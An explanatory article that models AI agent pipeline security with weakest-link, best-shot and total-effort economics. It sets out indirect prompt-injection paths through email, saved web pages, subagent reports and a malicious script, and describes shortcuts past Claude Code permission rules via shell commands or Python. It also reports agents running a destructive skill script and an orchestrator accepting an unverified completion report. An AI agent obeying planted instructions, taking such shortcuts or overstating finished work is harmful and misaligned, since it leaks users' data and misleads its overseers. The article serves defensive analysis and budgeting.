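# Weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort security in AI agent pipelines

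## What are the links in an AI agent pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps in a task and uses software tools to carry them out. An agent pipeline connects one or more agents with tools and stored data, so that one part's output becomes another's input. Companies use these pipelines to write code, handle correspondence and search large collections of documents. An attacker who gets one part to read a sentence may trigger an action at another, so the protection of the whole depends on how the parts connect. Those connections also determine which of three simple models from economics fits the pipeline. In these models, the protection of the whole equals that of the weakest part, equals that of the best part, or depends on the sum of all efforts.

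### Agents, tools and subagents

People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison recommends a definition by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic. They separate "workflows", in which developers fix the pattern of model calls in advance, from agents, which "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". An attacker can exploit either, but in an agent the model also picks the next tool, so text that influences the model can influence which action it takes.

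A model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or send a message. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness can also refuse the request, and this is the point at which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies its permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts but do not change what the harness allows.

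Many pipelines use several models. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) calls an architecture centralized when an orchestrator splits the user's request into parts, hands them to subagents and combines the results. In a decentralized architecture, agents pass work among themselves. Each subagent has its own context, the text a model has before it at one time. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrator sees only a subagent's final result, not its intermediate tool calls or their outputs. The purpose is to keep search results and file contents from crowding the orchestrator's context. In March 2026, Willison listed seven coding products with subagents, including OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor.

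Cost is another reason to delegate, since a cheaper model can do dull work such as reading through fifty files. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, study a strong orchestrator that relies on a weaker reader and describe this arrangement as the default in Claude Code and Codex. In both tools, however, the user usually has to choose the cheaper model. A user-defined subagent in Claude Code now runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it, and Codex subagents inherit the main session's model unless the user names another. The arrangement is still common enough to worry about, and the sample configurations in OpenAI's *Subagents* give code exploration and documentation lookup to smaller models.

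Agents also share memory: notes, summaries, plans or files that one agent writes and another reads, perhaps days later.

### Indirect prompt injection

A model receives everything as text, from the user's request to a stranger's web page. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) compare this with an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as a program. Language models separate instructions from data even less, because any text they read can influence what they do next.

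In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat them as part of its job. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a trip to Paris, the agent queries a flight search tool, and the tool's reply contains an instruction to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. The attacker only has to write something where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the user's account or the model. The planted text doesn't have to contain instructions. Wang and Mannby also tested forged records, which contain false claims that the agent might act on.

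### An office assistant and its four paths

A small company might use an AI assistant made up of an orchestrator and a subagent. The orchestrator, which runs on a strong model, reads the owner's email, runs scripts in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer), sends messages and changes files. It searches the web through the subagent, which runs on a cheaper model. The subagent returns a short report and saves copies of the pages it found in a shared folder, where the orchestrator can open them during later tasks. An outside attacker who wants the company's client list has four paths to it.

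- **Email.** The attacker writes to the owner. The orchestrator opens the message, treats a sentence in it as an instruction and sends the list with its "send message" tool.
- **Web page.** The attacker plants an instruction on a page that the subagent saves to the shared folder. On Thursday the orchestrator opens the saved copy for some other task and follows the attacker's words.
- **Subagent report.** The owner asks the assistant to send the list to a delivery partner. A forged page gives a false address for the partner, the subagent repeats it in its report, and the orchestrator, which never opened the page, sends the list there.
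- **Script.** The owner asks for the list to be tidied up. The assistant downloads a free clean-up script and runs it, and a line in the script sends the file to the attacker.

Even a simple system can have a report path. When Anthropic's Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads it, and the main model receives that call's answer instead of the raw page. This keeps some hostile text away from the main model, but the main model then has to judge the page from that answer.

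*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a test run of the script path. The user asked an agent to free disk space with an installed cache-cleaning skill, whose script offered a "safe mode" but contained destructive commands. The orchestrator read the skill's description, listed the script's folder without opening the script, and delegated the whole job. The subagent read the script but still ran it. The script deleted a software package cache and reported 476 MB recovered, and the orchestrator accepted the completion report without asking another agent to verify it.

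### From entry to harm

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw on 197 works on multi-agent systems to offer a vocabulary for such paths. They describe an attack by where the adversary starts, which interfaces their influence crosses, and what risk it leads to.

The adversary may control outside content or services, act as an authorized user, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router. The office attacker is in the outside position on all four paths. Yang and colleagues then distinguish six interfaces:

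- admission, where something enters the system;
- message transfer between agents;
- state propagation, where one agent writes what another later reads;
- authority transfer and action, which covers delegation and the use of privileged tools;
- collective commitment, such as a vote;
- detection and intervention, the checks themselves.

Seven families of risk come last. One is the confidentiality breach, as when the client list leaves the company. Another, called transitive authorization failure, occurs when instructions or delegated authority pass from agent to agent and produce effects outside their original purpose.

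| Path | Interfaces crossed | What sends the list | Meets a check on "send message"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Admission, action | The "send message" tool | Yes |
| Web page | Admission, state propagation, action | The "send message" tool | Yes |
| Subagent report | Admission, message transfer, action | The "send message" tool | Yes |
| Script | Admission, action | The script's own network connection | No |

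Yang and colleagues' running example resembles the report path. Outside content enters, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can send email or write code. Each step can look proper by itself. The system may accept the input, the intermediate task may seem reasonable, and the last agent may have every reason to obey the sender. The violation shows only when someone traces where the request came from and whose authority it carried. Even a good check will struggle to catch it if it sees only a single step.

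### The shortcut

Suppose the company now requires the owner to approve every outgoing message. Three of the four paths go through this check. The script avoids it by opening its own network connection instead of calling the "send message" tool, so the owner could still lose the list even after reviewing every message flawlessly. The script is a shortcut, meaning a path that skips a check that other paths to the same action must pass.

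Vendors document shortcuts of this sort in their own shipping products. Claude Code users can limit the web-fetch tool to approved sites, but Anthropic warns that this alone does not prevent network access, because a model that can use the shell can reach any address with ordinary command-line programs. Rules on shell commands match the text of the command, so a differently written command that runs the same program can bypass them. Rules that deny access to a file cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a Python script that opens the file directly.

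Anthropic's remedy is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on shell commands and every process they start, regardless of the command text. In the office, a sandbox that blocked unapproved network connections would stop the script by moving the check from the tool to the resource behind it. This is a step toward complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. Yang and colleagues make the general point that "local protection does not imply path closure".

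### Alternatives and layers

The attack succeeds if any one of the email, web, report or script paths works, so an attacker who fails by email may still succeed through a web page. Better email screening does not block the other three paths.

Within a single path, by contrast, the attacker must beat every layer of defense. An email with a hidden instruction might have to get past a filter on incoming mail, the orchestrator's trained resistance to such instructions, and the owner's approval. Strengthening any one layer makes the path harder to attack, at least as long as the others do not weaken in response.

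Whether a part is a layer depends on where it sits in the pipeline. Anthropic describes permissions and the sandbox as complementary layers, which is true on a path through the shell. But the sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes, so it doesn't back up the permission rules on a path through the built-in web-fetch tool. Similarly, the office subagent adds a layer if the orchestrator also opens the original page before acting on the report, because an attacker would then have to fool both models. If the orchestrator relies on the report, the attacker only has to fool the subagent's cheaper model.

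### Counting failures

Suppose an attacker sends the office 200 emails with hidden instructions, and the mail filter lets 16 through. Its miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that a check lets through, is 16 in 200, or 8 percent. The filter also blocks 20 of 1,000 legitimate emails, a false alarm rate of 2 percent. A stricter setting would usually lower the miss rate but raise the false alarm rate. Suppose 4 of the 16 emails that got through lead the assistant to send the client list. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is then 4 in 200, or 2 percent. It is lower than the filter's miss rate because other layers stopped the remaining 12.

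*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2 percent of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors, but even at 0.5 percent, one attempt in 200 works, and an attacker can send hundreds of emails for almost nothing.

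An attack success rate depends on the unit being counted. The office's 2 percent is a rate per email. If we instead count the weeks in which the list got out at all, the same four successes give a rate of 100 percent. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that compute attack success rates for multi-agent systems, with different units and definitions of success. They warn that 60 percent in one evaluation may measure a different event from 60 percent in another.

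The success rate also doesn't show which part of a pipeline failed. Arora and colleagues gave the same harmful request to two pipelines, and both carried it out. In the first, the orchestrator recognized the malicious intent, but a subagent without the full context did the work anyway. In the second, the orchestrator noticed nothing and a subagent refused, but the orchestrator then passed the job to another subagent, which complied. These failures would need quite different repairs, even though they count the same in the success rate.

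### Inherited failures and failures of interaction

Some failures in a pipeline don't depend on interaction between its agents. Yang and colleagues call an effect inherited if it stays largely unchanged when the relation between the agents is removed. The email path is an example, because the orchestrator would fall for the same message without the subagent. An amplified effect could occur with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, longer-lasting or more damaging. A composition-induced effect appears only in combination, as when an agent joins fragments of a request that look harmless separately but are harmful together. Other failures, such as collusion or vote rigging, have no meaning for a single agent.

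Removing the relation and running the attack again shows whether the relation helps the attack succeed. For the report path, the orchestrator would read the forged page itself. If it sends the list just as often, delegation had no effect. If it sends the list less often, delegation made the attack more likely to succeed, and spending money on making the orchestrator more resistant will not fix the problem.

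Researchers often don't compare a pipeline with a single agent. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works, of which 21 deal with inherited or amplified effects, and only six of those 21 make the comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a pipeline, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one model. Where no single-agent counterpart exists, 12 of 36 works vary the relation under study.

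A pipeline can complete more harmful requests than a single agent, or fewer. Arora and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4o, now an old model, on harmful requests from the user. On RedCode, a benchmark of dangerous coding tasks, a centralized pipeline completed 83.7 percent of the tasks and a single agent completed 62.5 percent. On AgentHarm, a set of more openly harmful requests, the same pipeline completed 29 percent and the single agent 57.3 percent. Most of the refusals that stopped the pipeline on AgentHarm came from its subagents.

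## What do the weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort models say?

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever contributed to it. Examples include a sea wall and the security of a system that several companies share. Each member of the group has a reason to free ride, which means letting the others contribute. The standard theory assumed that everyone gets the sum of all contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other ways contributions can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest contribution that anyone made, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest.

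### Hirshleifer's island

Hirshleifer's main example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island that will flood if the sea rises. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each islander can build a dike on their own stretch of coast, but the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. Later economists added the examples of a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge for which each member of a community supplies one link. The best-shot rule suits cases where one success is enough for everyone, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

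Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with city walls. If the city has one wall whose strength comes from all the builders' work, its defense depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height, the defense depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls, one inside another, it depends only on the highest.

Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule, and more under the best-shot rule, than when the good depends on the sum of their contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who builds a low dike floods too, so they gain nothing by relying on a neighbor's high one. Under the best-shot rule, a neighbor's success is as good as one's own. Hirshleifer used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior. When a community may survive only if each person does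 their duty, its situation is close to the weakest-link case.

The weakest-link rule has a different problem: nobody wants to build higher than the neighbors. Brooks reproduces a small game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and a coauthor that shows this. Two players can each pay 1, and each receives 2 if both pay, for a net gain of 1. A player who pays alone loses 1. Both paying is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Neither paying is also a Nash equilibrium, so the game can end with nothing built even though neither player wants to free ride. A player should pay only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to pay. If the game had ten players and all ten had to pay, each of the other nine would have to be about 93 percent likely to pay, assuming they decide independently.

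### Varian's payoffs

Varian applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. In the two-party version, the parties choose efforts x₁ and x₂. Each unit of effort costs party i an amount cᵢ, and a working system is worth vᵢ to that party. Party i's expected payoff is

vᵢ · P(F(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢ · xᵢ

F combines the efforts. It is x₁ + x₂ for total effort, min(x₁, x₂) for weakest link and max(x₁, x₂) for best shot. P turns the combined effort into the probability that the system works, which Varian calls reliability. P rises with effort, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. In this basic version nobody pays damages and no attacker responds to the defenses, though Varian adds both later in the paper.

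Suppose company 1 runs the office assistant's orchestrator and company 2 runs its search subagent. The parties have to be companies or teams because a software component, such as a mail filter, does not set its own budget. A working system is worth 10 to each company. Each unit of effort costs company 1 one unit of value and company 2, which has a less experienced security team, five. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) be the reliability at combined effort x, so one unit of effort gives 0.63, two give 0.86 and three give 0.95.

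A company working alone would add effort until the benefit of a little more effort, v · P′(x), fell to its cost, c. With this P, the slope P′(x) equals e^(−x), which is also the probability of failure, so the company would stop when that probability fell to c/v. Company 1 stops at a failure probability of 1/10 (a reliability of 0.90), after an effort of ln 10, or about 2.30. Company 2 stops at 5/10 (a reliability of 0.50), after ln 2, or about 0.69.

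For each rule, Varian compares the Nash equilibrium with the social optimum, the efforts that maximize the sum of the two players' payoffs. A single company that owned both parts of the pipeline, and valued it as much as the two players combined, would choose the optimum.

### Total effort

Under total effort, company 1 does all the work. Once it has supplied 2.30 units, extra effort would bring company 2 a benefit of 10 × 0.10 = 1 per unit, at a cost of 5. Company 2 therefore supplies nothing and still gets a reliability of 0.90. No other division is stable, because if company 2 were supplying part of the 2.30 units, it would gain by cutting back, and company 1 would make up the difference. In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, supplies all the effort.

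At the optimum, the cheaper company still does the work, but it counts the benefit to both companies. It continues until the probability of failure is 1/20, so reliability is 0.95 and effort is about 3.00. Company 1 will not go that far by itself, because the additional effort would cost it 0.69 and bring it only 0.50. Company 2 would receive another 0.50.

The company with the higher cost may also end up doing the work. If a working system were worth 100 to company 2, its ratio of 20 would exceed company 1's ratio of 10, and company 2 would supply all the effort, spending about 15 to reach a reliability of 0.95. At the optimum, company 1 would spend 4.70 and reach 0.99.

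In Gächter's two-person laboratory game, the equilibrium is for the person with the higher return from the public good to contribute everything and the other to contribute nothing, whoever moves first. Actual contributions were less extreme. Earlier experiments had already found a "pull of fairness" that competes with self-interest, so the zero for company 2 is best read as a tendency.

### Weakest link

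Under the weakest-link rule, effort beyond the other party's level is wasted, so each company matches the other up to its own stopping point. Company 1 would raise its effort to 2.30, but company 2 stops at 0.69, so company 1 does too. Company 2 has the lower ratio of benefit to cost, so its effort determines reliability, which is 0.50.

That is the best of many equilibria. Any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium, because a company that raises its effort alone gains nothing, and one that lowers it alone loses more in protection than it saves in effort. At 0, both companies do nothing and the system always fails. Varian considers the best equilibrium the natural one to expect, since both companies prefer it to all the others.

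At the optimum both companies again make equal efforts, since any excess would be wasted. One more unit of combined protection now costs 1 + 5 = 6 and benefits both companies, so effort should rise until the probability of failure is 6/20. Each company then contributes 1.20 units, and reliability is 0.70. This is lower than the 0.95 under total effort because the company with the higher cost can no longer leave the work to the other.

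Moving from 0.50 to 0.70 would raise company 1's payoff from 4.31 to 5.80 but lower company 2's from 1.53 to 0.98. Company 2 will refuse unless company 1 pays it at least 0.55, which is well below company 1's gain of 1.49.

Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* bears on this conflict. One diagram in the original paper gave the wrong shape to the preference curves of two contributors, A and B. Each curve joins the combinations of contributions that a person likes equally well. Where A contributes less than B, more from B does A no good, so A's curves must be vertical there, and B's must be horizontal where B contributes less. The correction doesn't change the equilibrium, which is at the top of the range in which the two contributors match each other. Between that point and the level the keener contributor would prefer, one side can gain only at the other's expense,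 and the efficient point lies within this stretch. For the two companies, the stretch runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and the efficient point is 1.20.

### Best shot

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort and writes that only one party will contribute, "the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio". This is correct in the example, where company 1 supplies 2.30 units and company 2 supplies none. The reverse arrangement is not an equilibrium. If company 2 supplied its 0.69 units, company 1 could free ride on a reliability of 0.50 for a payoff of 5, but it would get 9 − 2.30 = 6.70 by doing the work itself. The optimum is the same as under total effort, with 3.00 units from company 1 and a reliability of 0.95.

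Varian's statement fails when the two ratios are closer. If company 2's cost were 1.5 instead of 5, it would reach a reliability of 0.85 working alone. Company 1 would then get a payoff of 8.5 from free riding, compared with 6.70 from doing the work itself, so it stays idle. With company 1 idle, company 2 does best by supplying the effort. This is an equilibrium in which the company with the lower ratio is the sole contributor. The opposite arrangement, with company 1 working and company 2 idle, is also an equilibrium.

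Under total effort, the first arrangement would not be stable, because company 1 could raise company 2's 0.85 to 0.90 with little effort, and company 2 would then cut back. Under best shot, company 1 could not add to company 2's work. It would have to build a complete defense of its own, and the first 0.85 of reliability would only duplicate what company 2 already provides. Similarly, a second filter in a pipeline that catches the same attacks as the first adds nothing unless it is better than the first.

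Company 1 prefers to free ride as long as company 2's cost is below about 3.30, more than three times its own, so the ratios do not have to be very similar. At that limit, reliability is 0.67, compared with 0.90 when company 1 does the work. With two parties, the worse defender can therefore end up doing the work under best shot, which cannot happen under total effort.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Jhang-Li, 2006), a set of lecture slides on Varian's paper, gives the general condition, which is that the party with the higher ratio must get more from free riding on the other's effort than from working alone. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves a similar result for people who divide an income between private spending and a public good. Its best-shot game has one equilibrium for each "potentially active" player, meaning a player whose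 preferred contribution is large enough that all the others would rather free ride on it.

In their two-player example, each player's payoff is private spending multiplied by the level of the public good. If both have an income of 8, one player contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, and either player can be the contributor. The contributor gets a payoff of 16 and the free rider 32, so each would prefer the other to contribute. A player who expects to be the contributor can do better by giving 4 units of income to the other. The incomes are then 4 and 12, and only the richer player contributes. That player contributes 6, which raises the payoff to 24 for the player who gave the income away and 36 for the one who received it.

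The table gives the results for the original costs of 1 and 5.

| Rule | Efforts in equilibrium | Reliability in equilibrium | Efforts at the optimum | Reliability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.30 and 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 and 0 | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | Equal, at most 0.69 each | At most 0.50 | 1.20 each | 0.70 |
| Best shot | 2.30 and 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 and 0 | 0.95 |

The two companies' different costs explain why these numbers seem to contradict Hirshleifer's finding that the weakest-link rule makes undersupply milder. Even in the best equilibrium, the companies lose 14 percent of their possible joint payoff under weakest link, but only 2 percent under total effort. If both had a cost of 1, the best weakest-link equilibrium would match the optimum of 0.90, while total effort would still give 0.90 instead of the optimal 0.95. Hirshleifer's ranking is a reasonable guide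 for similar parties, but not for a pipeline that joins a large AI company to the developer of a free plug-in.

### More contributors

Varian also finds that reliability rises with the number of contributors under total effort and falls under weakest link. If all parties value the system equally, the party with the lowest cost of effort sets the equilibrium in the first case, and the party with the highest cost sets it in the second. A larger group is more likely to include both someone with a very low cost and someone with a very high one.

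Suppose every company values a working system at 10, and costs vary uniformly at random between 1 and 9. With the same P as before, the average reliabilities are as follows.

| Companies | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

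The weakest-link optimum doesn't fall as more companies join, because it depends on the average cost, which stays near 5. The equilibrium falls only because the company with the highest cost is unwilling to spend more, and the other 49 could in principle pay it to do so.

Varian shows that when all parties are identical, the weakest-link equilibrium and optimum are the same for any number of parties. Under total effort with identical parties, the equilibrium stays constant as their number grows, but the optimum rises because more parties would benefit from effort that no one has a reason to supply.

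The weakest-link result for identical parties requires that they know each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a version in which each party knows only its own cost. Even if the parties are alike before they learn their costs, this version has several equilibria, and the best one is inefficient. Companies rarely tell each other what security costs them, so this version is probably closer to a pipeline with several owners.

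Varian's constant optimum also assumes that each new party brings its own benefit as well as its own cost, which is not true of many pipelines. When a single company adds a subagent, it has one more part to protect, but the value of the whole pipeline may hardly change. If the pipeline is worth 20 and each part costs 1 per unit of effort, then under the weakest-link rule the company should stop when the probability of failure equals the number of parts divided by 20. The optimal reliability is therefore 0.90 with two parts but only 0.50 with ten. Reliability falls even though no one is free riding, because the company has to make each increase in effort on every part.

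### Taking turns

So far the parties have chosen at the same time. In the weakest-link case, if one company moves first and the other can see its choice, the first knows that the second will match it up to a point, so it doesn't risk being the only one to contribute. Varian shows that only the best of the earlier equilibria remains. The two companies reach a reliability of 0.50 and cannot get stuck at zero.

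Under total effort, reliability can fall if the companies move in turn. With costs of 1 and 1.5, company 1 would supply all the effort if both moved at once, for a reliability of 0.90. If company 1 moves first, it can commit itself to doing nothing, and company 2 will then supply only enough effort for a reliability of 0.85. Company 1 prefers this because its payoff rises from 6.70 to 8.5. Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. Here that is company 2, which would do nothing, and company 1 would then supply enough effort for a reliability of 0.90. With the original costs of 1 and 5, the order makes no difference, because company 2 working alone would do too little for company 1 to rely on it.

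Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. They wanted to explain why people free ride far less in practice than the traditional theory predicts, and one possible reason was that many real public goods do not depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. In theory, free riding should be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. When subjects moved in turn, their behavior strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they chose simultaneously by sealed bid, they made only "some partial progress toward the theoretical ideal".

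The weaker sealed-bid result is consistent with coordination being the main difficulty under weakest link. Cornes and Hartley also report that experiments have not supported the idea that players settle on an equilibrium because it is best for everyone. The two companies' figure of 0.50 is therefore a ceiling, and companies that cannot observe each other's security work may well end up below it.

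### Between the extremes

Few systems follow one of the three rules exactly. If the sea pours over an island's lowest dike but a higher dike next to it still slows the flood, protection depends mostly on the lowest dike and a little on the others. Hirshleifer proposed a simple family of rules for such cases. Each rule is a weighted sum in which a contribution's weight depends on its rank, with the largest weight on the smallest contribution. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With a weight of 1 on the smaller contribution and 0.5 on the larger, contributions of 2 and 4 give 4, which is between the minimum of 2 and the sum of 6.

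Cornes and Hartley use a different family, in which a single number ρ moves the rule from one extreme to the other. For n contributions g₁ to gₙ with equal weights, the level of the public good is

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, G is the sum of the contributions. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls toward minus infinity and the largest as ρ rises toward infinity. For example, contributions of 1 and 4 give 5 when ρ is 1, about 4.12 when ρ is 2, and almost exactly 1 when ρ is −10.

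Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium when ρ is below 1, where low contributors matter more, under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences. When ρ is above 1, there are typically several. In the case they work out, once ρ is large enough, the game has the same equilibria as the best-shot game, apart from borderline cases. In each of these equilibria, one player contributes and everyone else free rides.

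The approximation is much worse near the weakest-link extreme. With identical players, the single equilibrium approaches one of the many weakest-link equilibria as ρ falls, but in general not the best one. Suppose each player has an income of 12 and a payoff equal to private spending times the public good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, everyone contributes 6, however many players there are. In the equilibrium that Cornes and Hartley's limit selects, everyone contributes 4 with two players, 2 with five and 1 with eleven.

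Contributions fall because a player who gives slightly more than the others pays for the whole increase but raises the result by only a fraction of it, roughly 1/n when all contributions are equal. Applying the same limit to Varian's payoffs gives the two companies a reliability of 0.40 instead of 0.50, because the probability of failure settles at the sum of their ratios of cost to benefit, 0.1 + 0.5. With more companies the sum grows, so reliability falls even if their costs are identical. A system that is only approximately a weakest link can therefore do worse than the pure model's best case, and the difference grows with the number of parts.

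### Inner dikes

Brooks's more basic objection to Hirshleifer's island example is that islanders can build dikes around their own land, including on the side that faces a neighbor. If two people each own half of the island, one can build dikes along both their coast and the border, and stay dry even if the other builds nothing. The two can then have different levels of protection, so the lowest dike no longer decides the outcome for everyone.

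The inner dike costs more. The first islander builds the equivalent of three sides, and the second, who can use the inner dike as well, builds only two. Together they build five, where a shared dike around the whole coast would need four. Cooperation therefore saves the cost of the inner dike, a benefit that the simple weakest-link game leaves out. But Brooks shows that if the second islander cares very little about flooding, the two may be better off overall when the first builds an inner dike than when both have to share a dike of the same height. And once a community has built only the outer dike, an islander gains nothing by raising their own stretch of coast while another stretch remains low, as in the simple game.

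In the office assistant, having the orchestrator check the original web page would be an inner dike, but company 1 would then have to read pages it had hired company 2 to read.

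## Where should one operator spend when an attacker chooses the path?

Suppose a single company now owns the whole office assistant, including the orchestrator, the search subagent, the mail filter and the approval step. Nobody can free ride, because every cost and benefit falls on the same owner. The company must still decide how much to spend, and on which checks, knowing that an attacker will look for the easiest way in.

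### How much defense keeps an attacker away?

Varian adds an attacker in a short note at the end of the paper. The defender chooses effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system works. The attacker chooses effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if it fails. Reliability depends on the difference between the two efforts, so one unit of attack cancels one unit of defense. The payoffs are

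defender: v · P(x − y) − c · x

attacker: w · [1 − P(x − y)] − d · y

The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, c/v for the defender or d/w for the attacker. Varian concludes that if the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort.

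This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but its algebra covers only small changes in effort. With the curve from the two-company example, P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), each extra unit of attack does more damage than the one before, so an attacker who would lose money on a small attack may profit from a large one. Suppose an owner values a working system at 10, pays 1 per unit and stops at 2.30 units, for a reliability of 0.90. An attacker who values failure at 10 and pays 2 per unit has the higher ratio and, under the rule, should give up. A small attack does lose money, because each unit brings in 1 and costs 2. But 2.30 units of attack would cancel the whole defense for 4.61 and raise the probability of failure from 10 to 100 percent, a gain worth 9 to the attacker.

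If the attacker can see the defense before deciding, the owner needs about 4.97 units to deter this attack, more than twice the original amount. This is still worthwhile because it leaves the owner a payoff of about 4.96. Varian's other outcome is also flawed. At the effort levels given there, the defender's last unit of effort lowers the defender's payoff, so the defender would cut back.

### From miss rates to strength

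Effort in these models has no unit. For a check in a pipeline, the miss rate supplies one. Define the check's strength as

x = −ln(miss rate)

A check that lets everything through has a strength of 0. A check that misses 37 percent of attacks has a strength of 1, one that misses 10 percent has 2.3, and one that misses 1 percent has 4.6. Each added unit of strength removes 63 percent of the remaining misses. The three rules for combining efforts then follow from how the checks connect.

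If the layers on a path miss independently, their miss rates multiply, so their strengths add, as in the total-effort rule. In the earlier count of hostile emails, the mail filter's miss rate of 8 percent is a strength of 2.53, and the later layers' 25 percent is a strength of 1.39. Together they have a strength of 3.91, which corresponds to the overall success rate of 2 percent.

That calculation is exact only because the 25 percent came from emails that had already passed the filter. Suppose the filter catches the crude attacks and misses the clever ones. The later layers might then miss only 10 percent of all hostile emails. Someone who tested the layers separately would predict a success rate of 0.8 percent instead of the true 2 percent. That prediction would be right only if the layers were independent, meaning that getting past one did not change the chance of getting past the next.

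**Layers with the same blind spots protect only as well as the strongest one.** Suppose two mail filters have miss rates of 8 and 10 percent. If every email that slips past the better filter also slips past the other, the pair still misses 8 percent. Their joint strength is then the better filter's strength, 2.53, as under the best-shot rule. If their misses were independent, it would be 4.83. Where real layers fall between these extremes has to be measured.

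An attacker who can choose among paths takes the one with the highest miss rate, so the system is only as secure as its weakest path.

Put together, for independent layers, the strength of the system is

S = the minimum, over all paths, of the summed strengths of the layers on the path

and an attacker who takes the best path succeeds with probability e^(−S). One pipeline can therefore follow total effort along each path and weakest link across paths.

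*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) uses the same structure for ordinary computer networks. It defines risk as the highest probability of success on any path to the target, where a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Controls act independently in this model as well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets a solver usually find the best set of controls for a graph of 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes. Estimating how effective each control is remains the hard part. Malacaria and Zhang point out that nobody can observe a control's true effectiveness, so the solver's choice is optimal only for the assumed numbers.

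Strength also depends on how often the attacker can try. If each try has a fresh chance of success, 100 tries against a strength of 6 raise the probability of at least one success from 0.25 percent to 22 percent. As long as success remains unlikely, N tries reduce strength by about ln N, so the attacker's effort y in the difference x − y is about ln N. A first try is worth making when the prize times the miss rate exceeds the cost of trying. If the client list is worth $10,000 to a thief and an email costs one cent, deterring the thief requires a strength of 13.8, or one miss in a million. If each try cost $10 because the thief needed a new identity every time, a strength of 6.9 would be enough.

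### Six units on four paths

Suppose the owner has a budget of 6, and each unit spent on a check adds one unit to its strength. The assistant has four paths to the client list: email, web page, subagent report and script.

| Where the budget goes | Strength of the weakest path | Miss rate on that path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 on each path | 1.5 | 22% |
| 3 on email, 1 on each other path | 1 | 37% |
| 6 on one gate that all four paths cross | 6 | 0.25% |
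| 6 on a gate that the script path avoids | 0 | 100% |
| 3 on that gate, 3 on a sandbox for scripts | 3 | 5% |

The second allocation cuts the email miss rate to 5 percent, but the attacker uses another path. The gate does far better because it protects every path, provided that none bypasses it. If the operator spends the entire budget on the owner's approval of outgoing messages, the miss rate is 0.25 percent on three paths, but the attacker uses the fourth, a script that avoids approval.

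These figures are for one attempt on the worst path. An attacker who tries each of the four paths once against the equal split succeeds 64 percent of the time if the outcomes are independent. An attacker who tries four times against the single gate succeeds about 1 percent of the time.

The last row of the table shows what to do when no single gate covers every path. The owner finds the smallest set of checks such that every path crosses at least one, which graph theorists call a minimum cut, and divides the budget equally among them. With k checks, each gets 6/k. No arrangement of independent layers can do better with the same budget. Because k is the smallest possible number, there are k paths with no check in common. Their strengths add up to at most 6, so the weakest has at most 6/k.

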